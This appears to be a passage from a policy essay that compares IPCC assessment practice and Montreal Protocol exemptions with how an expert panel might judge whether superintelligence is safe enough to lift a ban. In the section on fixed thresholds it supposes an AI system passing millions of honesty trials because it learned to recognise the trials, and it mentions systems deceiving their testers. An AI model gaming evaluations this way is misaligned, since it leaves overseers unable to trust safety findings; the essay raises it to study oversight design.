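The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *27th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-27)* (2007) describes how delegates drew this line in Valencia, where they approved the fourth assessment's Synthesis Report. According to the draft, mitigation was necessary because unmitigated climate change would probably exceed the capacity of natural and human systems to adapt. The United States, Saudi Arabia and India wanted to delete "mitigation is necessary", while Germany and Norway wanted to keep it. The delegates deleted the phrase but kept the prediction, leaving readers to decide whether mitigation was necessary.

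Sometimes the IPCC has no neutral option. In Lima in October 2025, governments planned a report on how to measure technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air or water. Some delegates thought it should cover only technologies known to be environmentally safe. Others replied that the IPCC should not make that judgement and should stay "technology neutral". According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025), governments agreed to include capture from water already processed by inland and coastal facilities, and to hold an expert meeting on the more contentious ocean methods. Including the ocean methods might have made them look respectable, and leaving them out might suggest that they were unsafe.

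### The "burning embers"

In 2001 the IPCC published a diagram, nicknamed the "burning embers", that shows how risks grow as the planet warms but does not name a dangerous temperature. It has one column for each of the IPCC's five "reasons for concern": threatened systems such as coral reefs, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm between groups of people, total harm worldwide, and large abrupt changes such as the disintegration of an ice sheet. Each column turns from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises.

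Mahony and Hulme (2012), in *The Colour of Risk*, interviewed eleven scientists who had worked on the diagram. An early proposal ran from green to red, based on a traffic-light diagram from about 1990 that turned amber at 1°C of warming above pre-industrial levels and red at 2°C. The IPCC authors rejected green because it would have suggested that some warming was safe, which they did not believe. They had few studies to work from, so they used their own judgement to decide where each colour began.

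The IPCC now defines four levels of risk.

| Colour | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| White | Undetectable | Scientists cannot detect any impacts and attribute them to climate change |
| Yellow | Moderate | They can do both with at least medium confidence |
| Red | High | Impacts are severe and widespread |
| Purple | Very high | Severe impacts are very likely to be irreversible or persistent, and people have little ability to adapt |

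The change from white to yellow is mostly a scientific matter, since it depends on detection and attribution. To change a column from yellow to red, authors must judge whether an impact is "severe", and two people with the same data could reasonably disagree. The IPCC gives authors criteria, including the harm's size, likelihood and timing, and people's ability to respond, but no formula for combining them.

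*Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)* (Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues, 2025) describes how IPCC authors now set the risk levels. Each expert in a group first judges separately how the risk changes with temperature. The experts then compare and discuss their answers over several rounds. They end up with the temperatures at which each change of level begins and is complete, and a rating of their confidence. Marbaix and colleagues warn that there may be no single explanation for the result, and that some of the reasoning cannot be recovered without a record of the discussions.

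When the IPCC's diagrams are combined, leaving out cases where people adapt a great deal, half of the assessed risks rise from moderate to high between 1.5°C and about 2 to 2.3°C of warming. These temperature thresholds also change as evidence accumulates. Several of the thresholds for the IPCC's "reasons for concern" shifted by roughly 1°C between the fifth and sixth assessments. According to the Met Office's *Reasons for concern*, the IPCC lowered its threshold for a high risk of large abrupt changes to 2.5°C in 2018 because of new assessments of a possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet.

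Others soon extracted from the diagram the number that the IPCC had declined to give. Mahony and Hulme describe how the climate scientists Michael Mastrandrea and Stephen Schneider took the temperature at which each column turned red and treated these points as a consensus estimate of danger. Mastrandrea and Schneider then calculated that climate policy could cut the probability of dangerous interference from about 45% to nearly zero. The calculation was legitimate, but it gave the colours a precision that the people who chose them had deliberately avoided.

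### The missing diagram of 2007

Late in the fourth assessment, some authors presented governments with an updated diagram, in which the red began at lower temperatures, at the approval session on impacts. Schneider, who helped lead the chapter, later reported that four countries dependent on fossil fuels "accepted the text but refused the figure", apparently because it was "too much of a judgment". Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC* quotes the journalist Andrew Revkin, who reported that the main opposition came from officials of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

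These officials had a procedural argument as well, because the underlying chapter contained no version of the diagram. Mahony and Hulme also blame the tight timetable and objections from the Working Group's leadership.

The reasons for concern came up again in Valencia that November, where a contact group met seven times to discuss them. The United States questioned the group's mandate and objected to the concept of "key vulnerabilities". When Belgium asked for a figure showing past and future reasons for concern, the authors said it would be difficult to produce, and delegates used an existing figure about ecosystems instead. But governments approved a sentence stating that all five reasons for concern had become stronger since 2001.

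Two years later, *Assessing dangerous climate change* (2009) published the updated diagram. Most of the people who wrote the paper had worked on the chapter. It estimated that significant or substantial consequences would follow from smaller rises in temperature than the IPCC had thought in 2001. The diagram appeared again in the fifth assessment. A draft related it to the temperature limits that governments were then discussing, and Britain, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing the diagram's dotted lines so that it would look scientifically neutral.

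### From a diagram to a temperature goal

At a conference in Cancún in 2010, governments themselves adopted the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, which people had treated as a "safe limit" since the 1990s, according to *Threshold, budget and deadline*. *A methodological framework to operationalize climate risk management* says the embers informed both this goal and the later 1.5°C goal.

Between 2013 and 2015, experts and government negotiators reviewed the 2°C goal at a series of meetings under the climate convention. The report on these meetings concluded that warming of up to 2°C should not be considered safe, and that 2°C was better seen as a limit to defend. In the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments promised to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, the limit small island states had campaigned for.

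In Paris, governments also invited the IPCC to produce a special report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and the emissions paths that would lead to it. They had already set the goal, so the IPCC never had to pick the number. Its 2018 report compared 1.5°C with 2°C. It expected coral reefs to decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C. The Arctic Ocean would lose all its summer sea ice about once a century at 1.5°C and at least once a decade at 2°C. To stop at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the world would have to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

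The IPCC did not recommend either limit, but its comparison probably left most readers thinking that 1.5°C was better than 2°C. *Threshold, budget and deadline* argues that the IPCC helped to establish the idea that a threshold exists, without explicitly prescribing one. This is fair, since the "burning embers" diagram made it natural to look for a threshold. But governments still chose the threshold, and they could have chosen a different one from the same diagram.

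### The International Court of Justice

Neutral findings can later acquire legal weight. In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about climate change. The judges discussed the science with IPCC authors in November 2024 and gave their advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. They treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science, as the states in the case generally did.

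The judges concluded that 1.5°C had become the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, although in the agreement itself it comes second to "well below" 2°C. They relied on decisions governments made at later climate conferences. In Glasgow in 2021, for example, governments recognised that the effects of climate change would be much smaller at 1.5°C and repeated the IPCC's figure of a 45% cut in emissions. The judges also found that states must prepare climate plans capable of contributing adequately to the goal, and that a state that fails to take appropriate action against emissions may be breaking international law.

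The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it in any court. The IPCC had compared two temperatures, governments had used the comparison to choose one, and judges then decided what that choice committed governments to. Scientists never had to say what was dangerous. But a government that approved the IPCC's summary in 2018 could not have known exactly what courts would later do with it. In a superintelligence assessment, everyone would know the legal effect of a safety finding before the authors started writing.

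### "Safe" and "dangerous"

"Safe" combines a factual question and a question of values, as "dangerous" does. How likely people are to lose control of a system, and how many would die if they did, are factual questions, even if they are hard to answer. Whether to accept the risk depends partly on what people would gain. Suppose experts agreed that a superintelligence had a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of curing most diseases within ten years. An old man with cancer might want to go ahead and the parents of a newborn might not, and neither would have made a scientific mistake.

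Superintelligence would also probably benefit the developer's shareholders and home country first, while everyone would share the risk of extinction, including people in countries with no say in the matter. The IPCC has a separate column for the distribution of harm because a worldwide total can hide this kind of unfairness.

A panel on AI could draw its own burning embers diagram, with columns for loss of control, misuse, unemployment and the concentration of power. The obvious candidate for the vertical axis is the amount of computation used in training. But better algorithms keep changing what a given amount of computation can do, whereas a degree of warming is a fixed measure, so the panel would probably have to redraw the diagram for each generation of systems.

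Values also affect the factual part. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. IPCC authors can largely avoid this judgement by reporting a probability or a level of confidence and letting governments decide whether it is enough, but scientists who had to answer yes or no would have to make it themselves.

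### Two designs for a safety verdict

The panel could issue a yes-or-no verdict itself, as a medical committee does when it votes on a drug. The panel's members could then consider dangers that nobody had foreseen when governments set it up. But a few dozen unelected experts would be deciding how much risk everyone else should run. The IPCC's 2001 answer implies that their expertise gives them no special authority to do this.

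Alternatively, governments could set a threshold in advance, and the panel would report only whether a system meets it. For example, governments might require high confidence that the chance of losing control of a system is below one in a million per year. They would answer to their citizens for choosing that number, and the panel would stay neutral, much as the IPCC does.

Climate scientists already do something similar with the Paris goal. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years. Governments chose that threshold, and the researchers can report on it without saying whether 1.5°C is dangerous.

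Even a threshold this simple needs careful definition. The Paris Agreement doesn't specify how many years to average, so scientists could record a single year above 1.5°C in 2024 without concluding that the world had missed the goal. It also doesn't specify whether to measure the air temperature above the sea or the water temperature at its surface. Marbaix and colleagues note that the IPCC treats the two as roughly equivalent, with an uncertainty of about 10%. At today's level of warming, that uncertainty is about as large as the gap that remained between warming and 1.5°C in 2025.

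Few people fight over that tenth of a degree, because nothing happens automatically when warming passes 1.5°C. If every coal mine had to close on that day, governments would dispute the temperature readings. The main objection to having a panel check a threshold is that if its report triggers a legal effect, people will fight over the report as if it were the decision. In 2007, delegates needed seven meetings to agree on the reasons for concern, even though these had no legal effect.

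The objection is strong, but it applies at least as much to a panel that issues its own verdict, since opponents could attack the panel's values as well as its evidence. With a fixed threshold, governments could at least settle the definitions before any company applied, when nobody yet knew exactly who would benefit from a looser definition. They could also require a separate vote before lifting a ban. Companies would still lobby the panel, but they would also have to lobby governments.

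A fixed threshold can also turn out to be the wrong one. Governments might require a system to complete three million trials without deceiving its testers, and a system might pass because it had learned to recognise the trials. The panel would then have to report that the system had met the threshold, even if every member thought it dangerous. Governments could let the panel declare that a threshold no longer measures what they intended, which would keep the ban in place until they set a new threshold. This would give the experts only the power to delay the lifting of the ban.

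Governments would still need help choosing the threshold. A risk limit of one in a million is easy to write into law, but no panel could currently show that a superintelligence met it. A requirement for successful forecasts or repeated experiments would be easier to check, but governments would first have to ask experts how safe a system that met it would be. Governments took eighteen years to get from "dangerous" to 2°C, even though they already knew how to measure temperature.

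## The deadlock over the seventh assessment and the speed of AI

Even with a threshold in place, a panel would need time to find out whether a system met it. The IPCC completed its six assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023, five to nine years apart, while AI companies release new models every few months. Governments have argued since January 2024 about when the main reports of the seventh assessment should appear and still haven't decided.

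### What fills a cycle

The seventh cycle began in July 2023, when governments elected Jim Skea, a British energy researcher, to chair the IPCC. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), governments decided in January 2024 which reports to produce and agreed on outlines for the three Working Groups in early 2025. The IPCC then chose the authors, who first met together that December.

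These preparations took 29 months. Under most of the schedules being discussed, Working Group I would finish in May 2028, after another 29 months of drafting, review and approval. A panel that needed to work faster could therefore try to shorten its elections, outlining and nominations before it rushed the science.

### The argument over 2028

Governments disagree about whether all three Working Groups should report in time for the second "global stocktake". Every five years, countries use a stocktake to review their collective progress towards the goals of the Paris Agreement. The second one ends at a climate summit in late 2028 and should inform the next round of national targets.

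Small island states, the least developed countries and many developed countries want the reports by then. At the Lima meeting in October 2025, Vanuatu argued that a delay would deprive countries of scientific information before important negotiations. Antigua and Barbuda added that the proposed cycle of about six and a half years was similar in length to the last two, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025).

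Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia and Kenya are among the countries that want more time, with some reports appearing in 2029. They argue that overlapping reviews favour governments with large staffs, and that scientists need time to fill gaps in the research on developing countries. Kenya called a slower schedule a "great equaliser". *IPCC’s AR7 timeline impasse persists over ‘science’ versus ‘politics’ divide* (Bomzan, 2026) reports that India wants no back-to-back reviews, no reviews during UN climate talks and a minimum period for authors to absorb comments. India also objects to timing a scientific assessment to suit one political process.

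These requests are reasonable, since a right to review a draft is of little use to a government with nobody free to read it. But Lisa Schipper, a geographer who worked on the sixth assessment, told Carbon Brief that refusing to set a deadline was "a clear tactic" for playing down climate science. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima talks for the Quaker UN Office, thought the blocking governments had some genuine concerns, including that the IPCC's leaders had not engaged enough with their proposals. Fielder-Cook also thought these governments could have overcome other problems they raised, such as reviews that fell in holiday periods. Small island states had even fewer staff and had not complained about the holiday reviews.

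The countries that wanted 2028 could be inflexible too. In Bangkok in March 2026, several of them declined to discuss India's alternative timetable. Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to the slower schedule, lists 23 countries that backed a draft decision to set up a task group on the timeline. Thirty others preferred no decision text.

### Addis Ababa and the 2027 budget

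In October 2026, governments met in Addis Ababa and failed for the sixth time in a row to agree on a schedule. They had narrowed the choice to four options, listed in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026).

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
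| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

None of these would deliver all three reports before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. Some countries had asked for that in 2024, but two years later Skea noted in a paper that it no longer looked feasible. The countries that wanted a slower schedule had come closer to getting one only because time had passed.

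Skea said the Addis Ababa talks ran past their closing time and many delegations had to leave, notably those of small countries vulnerable to climate change, according to Al-Monitor's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026).

Governments also failed to agree on a budget in Addis Ababa, so the IPCC risked having no approved funds for 2027. They met again online and agreed on a 2027 budget on 4 December, but put off the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea was encouraged by the constructive tone. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading" because the work would continue "under very difficult conditions", as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports.

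According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), Skea had warned in April that the IPCC could publish all the reports by the end of 2028 only if governments chose a schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that preferred 2029 have largely got their way without persuading the others.

### What doubles every four to seven months

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study of how long a software task leading AI systems can complete. For certain kinds of task, this length has been doubling every four to seven months. If the trend held, the growth over any period would be:

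growth factor = 2^(months elapsed ÷ months per doubling)

| Period | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 2.8 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | 380 times | 33,000 times |

The shortest interval between two IPCC assessments is five years, enough time for the length of tasks AI can do to double 8.6 to 15 times. At the slower rate, AI that could do one-hour tasks when an assessment began would be doing tasks that take a person 380 hours, or more than nine weeks of full-time work, when it ended. At the faster rate, the tasks would take a person about sixteen years. Even in the six months between the last IPCC report's literature cut-off and its publication, tasks would become two or three times as long.

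These figures are based on the time a skilled person needs to do a task, which Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) describes as "task complexity". The best-known version is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a chosen success rate, usually 50%. A time horizon 380 times longer doesn't make a system 380 times as intelligent or dangerous, and it doesn't show whether people can control the system.

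Most of the tasks are also ones that a computer can check. METR recently added some that need judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A panel would need both skills, so it could not yet count on AI to speed up the hardest parts of an assessment.

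*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with internal data from two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap with OpenAI's data stayed at a factor of 33, AI performance on real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 to 35 months, but improve at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, the table overstates progress on real work.

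The doubling time itself is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Progress could also speed up. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, a group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their estimates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all of them expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027. If they are right, this will happen before the IPCC publishes any of the three main reports it has been preparing since 2023.

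A slow panel would also risk relying on outdated tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that the top score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once every leading system scores near 100%, a test no longer distinguishes them. Climate scientists can use the same kind of thermometer for a century, but an AI panel that chose its tests at the outline stage might find most of them useless by publication.

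### Faster formats

The IPCC considered speeding up in 2017, when it noticed that its cycles did not match the stocktakes held every five years. It could shorten the cycle to five years, lengthen it to ten with an update halfway, or keep it at seven and write special reports for the stocktakes. The group that studied these options could not agree on one.

An IPCC special report saves time by covering less, but it goes through the same rounds of review and line-by-line approval as a full assessment. The report on 1.5°C took 34 months, from the governments' invitation in December 2015 to their approval of the summary in October 2018. On the trend above, the tasks AI can do would become 29 to 360 times longer in that time.

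Climate scientists, many of them IPCC authors, also publish a yearly update of the main indicators, such as how much people have warmed the planet. Journal referees check it, but governments don't review or approve it. The scientists can do this every year because they mostly reuse methods the IPCC has already assessed. An AI panel could do the same once it had methods that everyone trusted, but at present it would have to assess new methods nearly every year.

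The International AI Safety Report is published yearly and does not need government approval. Governments only nominate advisers, and the experts had full discretion over the content of the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In late 2025 the project also published two shorter updates between its yearly editions. Such updates can report a new capability within months, but they cover only a few topics and leave outsiders little time to find mistakes.

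The UN panel was faster still, publishing its preliminary report about four months after its first meeting. It also kept full control of the text, which it describes as "a broad consensus among its members", although it does not expect any member to endorse every point. This rule is sensible for a broad survey but would be a poor one for a safety certificate, because before lifting a ban, governments would need to know if the specialists on deception had doubts about the paragraph on deception.

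### Delay with and without a ban

One objection to an IPCC-style panel is that it would always be assessing last year's AI. This is a serious problem for warnings, because no ban on superintelligence is in force and companies keep building while the experts deliberate. By the time the panel warned that a system had deceived its testers, the company might have replaced it with a more capable one. The panel should therefore issue warnings quickly and without line-by-line approval, even if some turn out to be wrong.

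Under an enforced ban, developers would have to wait for the panel, and those who wanted the ban lifted would have to show that superintelligence was safe. If the assessment took nine years, the ban would last at least nine years. If superintelligence would in fact be safe and could cure cancer, many people would die of cancer during the wait. But a mistaken finding of safety could kill everyone, so the panel should take the extra time if doing so would make that mistake much less likely.

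However, algorithms could keep improving and computing could keep getting cheaper under a ban. Suppose better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result every year. After five years, a run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what had once taken 3.2 × 10²⁵, more than three times the Sanders-Casar bill's threshold for an advanced system. If the price of computing also halved every two and a half years, a secret project could by then buy four times as much computing for the same money.

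These rates are only illustrative, and progress might be slower under a ban that also restricted research, as the MIRI draft would. But research is harder to monitor than a large data centre, and researchers could use existing AI systems. Governments would probably have to lower the computing limit several times while they waited for a finding on safety.

An enforced ban would therefore need a fast assessment as well as a slow one. Every year, a small technical group could estimate what a developer could achieve with the largest permitted training run, much as climate scientists update their indicators. Governments could wait many years for a finding that superintelligence was safe, but if they waited that long to lower the limit on training runs, somebody might build superintelligence legally.

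### Using the schedule to obstruct

Some governments would have reasons to delay either assessment. A state with a secret project would gain from every extra year its rivals obeyed the ban, so it might try to postpone the safety finding. A state that wanted to build as much as the rules allowed might try to postpone the yearly estimate.

Neither would have to dispute any science. In Bangkok, governments argued over whether the timeline belonged on the agenda, and failed to approve the minutes of their previous three meetings. Saudi Arabia warned there that leaving the timeline until October could endanger the budget, and in October governments agreed on neither the timeline nor the budget. A large donor can also slow the work by withholding money. The United States has provided 30% of direct contributions to the IPCC over its history, but by mid-2025 had paid nothing for that year, according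 to Carbon Brief.

States could also obstruct the assessment by rushing it. A government eager to lift the ban might insist on a safety finding within a year, knowing that few other countries had enough AI experts to check the draft in time. The minimum review period that India requested would be good protection against this.

Indefinite delay could also cause the ban to collapse. If governments could not agree on when the panel should report, countries that had accepted the ban as temporary might conclude that it was permanent and leave.

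The agreement that created the ban could prevent some of this by fixing the panel's reporting dates and minimum review periods in advance. The previous year's budget could carry over if governments failed to agree on a new one, and a majority vote could settle procedural disputes. The computing limit could fall by a set amount each year unless governments agreed to keep it unchanged, so a state that blocked the yearly estimate would get a stricter limit.

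## The Montreal Protocol's exemptions for banned chemicals

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments ban chemicals and then decide on individual exemptions with advice from expert panels. If governments deadlock over an exemption, the ban stays in place. This process is closer to a conditional ban on superintelligence than anything the IPCC does.

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, scientists warned in the early 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. The Montreal Protocol has worked well. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*.

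### Three panels and binding decisions

Article 6 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* requires governments to review the treaty's controls at least every four years. Three panels advise them. The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what extra ultraviolet light does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel looks for replacements for banned chemicals and evaluates requests for exemptions.

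Scientists make up most of the first two panels, but the technology panel also includes many people from industry. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2026) has 21 members and five specialist committees, with more than 150 unpaid experts in all. Some work for universities or governments, and others work for companies such as Trane Technologies, which makes air conditioners, and Collins Aerospace, which supplies fire-extinguishing systems for aircraft. The Meeting of the Parties, at which all member governments vote, appoints the panel's members for up to four years at a time. They serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments or companies.

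The panels only advise, but governments can turn their advice into law quickly. To tighten the limits on a chemical that the treaty already controls, governments make an "adjustment". If they cannot reach consensus, they can adopt it with two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. Under the treaty text from the Ozone Secretariat, the adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice. Governments can also use a separate procedure to add chemicals to the treaty on the basis of the panels' assessments.

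The two-thirds vote proposed for the UN's AI panel would only have settled the wording of a report. Under a treaty like the Montreal Protocol, the United States or China would be legally bound by a stricter limit on AI training even if it were outvoted, although it could leave the treaty.

### How a country gets an exemption

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, which governments adopted in 1992, sets a test for "essential uses" of banned chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, which they adopted five years later, sets a different test for "critical uses" of methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil. A use must meet every condition of the relevant test.

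| Condition | Essential use | Critical use of methyl bromide |
|---|---|---|
| Need | The use is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life | Going without methyl bromide would cause a "significant market disruption" |
| Alternatives | None is available that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment | The same, but an alternative must also be available to the user and suit the crop and circumstances |
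| Minimisation | The country has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions | The country has taken all technically and economically feasible steps to do so |
| Stocks | Existing or recycled supplies are not sufficient in quantity and quality, bearing in mind what developing countries need | The same |
| Research | No condition | The country is making an appropriate effort to develop alternatives and get them approved |

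A country that wants an essential-use exemption must nominate the use at least nine months before the meeting that will decide on it, or six months before for halons, which are gases used to put out fires. A committee of the technology panel examines the nomination, consulting other experts if necessary, and recommends how much of the chemical to allow and for how long. It also considers how the country could limit emissions, whether existing stocks would be enough, and how to make alternatives available sooner.

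The panel's report is due at least three months before the Meeting of the Parties. A working group open to all governments discusses the report, and the parties make the decision at the meeting. In later reports, the panel also considers whether uses that once qualified still do.

The panel sometimes cuts a request. Ukraine asked for 98.7 tonnes of CFCs for 2004. An Ozone Secretariat document shows that the panel recommended 83.5 tonnes, which governments approved. But for 2005 the panel recommended all but about two of the 3,270 tonnes that countries had requested by then. Countries may have learned to ask only for what they could justify, or the panel may have been lenient.

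Exemptions can be very precise. The Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties* lists one of just 25 kilograms for the European Union.

### CFC inhalers

Most of the exempted CFCs went into metered-dose inhalers, which use a propellant gas to spray medicine into the lungs of people with asthma and other lung diseases. In 1998 manufacturers were using about 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make some 500 million inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998). A sudden ban would have put patients at risk, so this use was clearly necessary for health.

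The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* gives the amounts that governments approved for all exempted uses of CFCs.

| Year | CFCs approved (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 13,870 |
| 1998 | 11,989 |
| 2000 | 8,367 |
| 2002 | 7,134 |
| 2004 | 7,720 |
| 2005 | 3,321 |
| 2006 | 2,039 |
| 2008 | 937 |
| 2009 | 682 |
| 2010 | 2,488 |
| 2012 | 908 |
| 2014 | 532 |
| 2015 | 258 |
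| 2016 | 0 |

Exemptions rose in 2010, when the ban on CFCs began to apply to developing countries, which then needed exemptions of their own. China alone received exemptions for 972 tonnes that year. By 2015 only China and Russia still had exemptions for CFCs.

The amounts fell because companies developed two good replacements, an inhaler that uses a hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) as its propellant and a dry-powder inhaler that needs no propellant. Governments also pushed countries to switch. In 2003 they decided that a developed country could get no more CFCs for essential uses from late 2005 unless it had submitted a plan to phase out CFC inhalers containing only salbutamol, a common asthma drug. A later document from the Ozone Secretariat quotes this rule.

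An exemption was also only an upper limit. Governments allowed the United States 1,000 tonnes for 2007, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let manufacturers make or import only 167, as its *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* records. Worldwide, inhaler makers used about 300 tonnes in 2013, according to *Succes for the replacement of CFCs by HFCs in pharmaceutical aerosols* (2015), although governments had approved 696.

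The HFCs that replaced the banned propellants don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments are now reducing them under the same treaty, so inhaler makers have to change propellants a second time. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reports that the first inhaler with a less harmful propellant has gone on sale in Britain.

### Methyl bromide

The first exemptions for methyl bromide were somewhat larger than the first ones for CFCs, and harder to defend. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, and developing countries by 2015. But many growers, especially strawberry growers, depended on it, and the test for exemptions let their governments cite economic harm.

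The panel also had less to check under this test, because the country seeking the exemption decided for itself whether a ban would cause a significant market disruption. The panel reviewed only the other conditions, such as whether the country had looked for alternatives.

Governments held a special meeting in March 2004 to settle the first exemptions. The US Congressional Research Service (2004) mentions conflict at the meeting involving European Union negotiators. Countries asked for 18,704 tonnes for 2005 and got 16,050. The United States received 9,553 of these, nearly 60%. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (2024) lists the amounts approved since then.

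| Year | Developed countries (tonnes) | Developing countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 16,050 | – |
| 2007 | 9,161 | – |
| 2009 | 5,255 | – |
| 2011 | 2,343 | – |
| 2013 | 611 | – |
| 2015 | 412 | 333 |
| 2017 | 35 | 255 |
| 2019 | 34 | 82 |
| 2021 | 34 | 36 |
| 2023 | 34 | 19 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 2025 | 2.9 | 0 |

PAN North America, a group that campaigns against pesticides, says environmentalists warned in 1997 that an economic test would open the door to more use of methyl bromide. The US government argued that methyl bromide differed significantly from chemicals such as CFCs, and that the panel's committee had to take this into account. This is partly right, because a pest treatment that works in one soil and climate may fail in another, while an inhaler works the same way everywhere. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1*, governments acknowledged that alternatives existed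 for most uses but were not always feasible for the growers who had asked for exemptions. They also called the exemptions "limited, temporary derogations".

Two facts suggest that the early exemptions were too generous. US companies held 12,994 tonnes of methyl bromide in stock in 2004, more than their government had requested for all of 2005. The panel notes that stocks are private property, and that owners may be keeping them for other countries or for uses outside the ban. Even so, such a large stock is hard to reconcile with the condition that exemptions be granted only when existing supplies are insufficient. The European Union's exemptions also fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009, while the United States kept getting exemptions until 2016.

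But the exemptions shrank to almost nothing. The last allowed a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada to use 2.85 tonnes. The provincial government wouldn't allow the main chemical alternatives because they might contaminate groundwater. The committee questioned Canada, discussed the request at a four-day meeting in Vietnam and recommended the full amount, which governments granted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*. No country nominated a critical use in 2026.

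A far larger use never went through this procedure. The treaty doesn't limit the methyl bromide that exporters and importers use to kill pests in traded goods such as timber and fruit. They used about 8,000 tonnes for this in 2024, and the concentration of methyl bromide in the air has stopped falling. The United States also applies this exemption to some treatment of nursery soil, a use that other countries treated as banned and phased out. A ban on superintelligence with a blanket exception for national security could have the same weakness, because governments would have a reason to describe their most ambitious projects as military.

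### Industry experts on the panel

Some critics see the methyl bromide exemptions as a case of industry having too much influence over a treaty. In *From Precaution to Profit* (2013), the sociologist Brian Gareau argues that the exemptions came to put the profits of US agribusiness, especially strawberry growers, ahead of the treaty's precautionary aims.

In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, gives the main defence of industry's role. He credits the technology panel with making deep cuts possible, because its industry experts knew which alternatives would work and could solve technical problems together. At least five of the 39 members of the committee that now covers inhalers work for companies that make them, including AstraZeneca and GlaxoSmithKline, and few outsiders would know as much about how to make an inhaler without CFCs.

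Both arguments are plausible, and the two cases suggest when each applies. Inhaler companies could profit from the end of CFCs by selling the replacements, while strawberry growers gained little from giving up a pesticide that worked. An AI company that hoped to build superintelligence would be more like the growers, because no permitted product would be worth as much to it. A company that sold narrower, permitted systems might be a better source of experts on alternatives, although it would have its own reason to exaggerate how good those alternatives were.

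The ozone treaty is more open about these interests than the IPCC. Anyone can read its committee members' disclosure forms online, while the IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Disclosure of Interest Declaration*, for instance, Ian Porter, a co-chair of the methyl bromide committee, reports having led research on alternatives to the gas.

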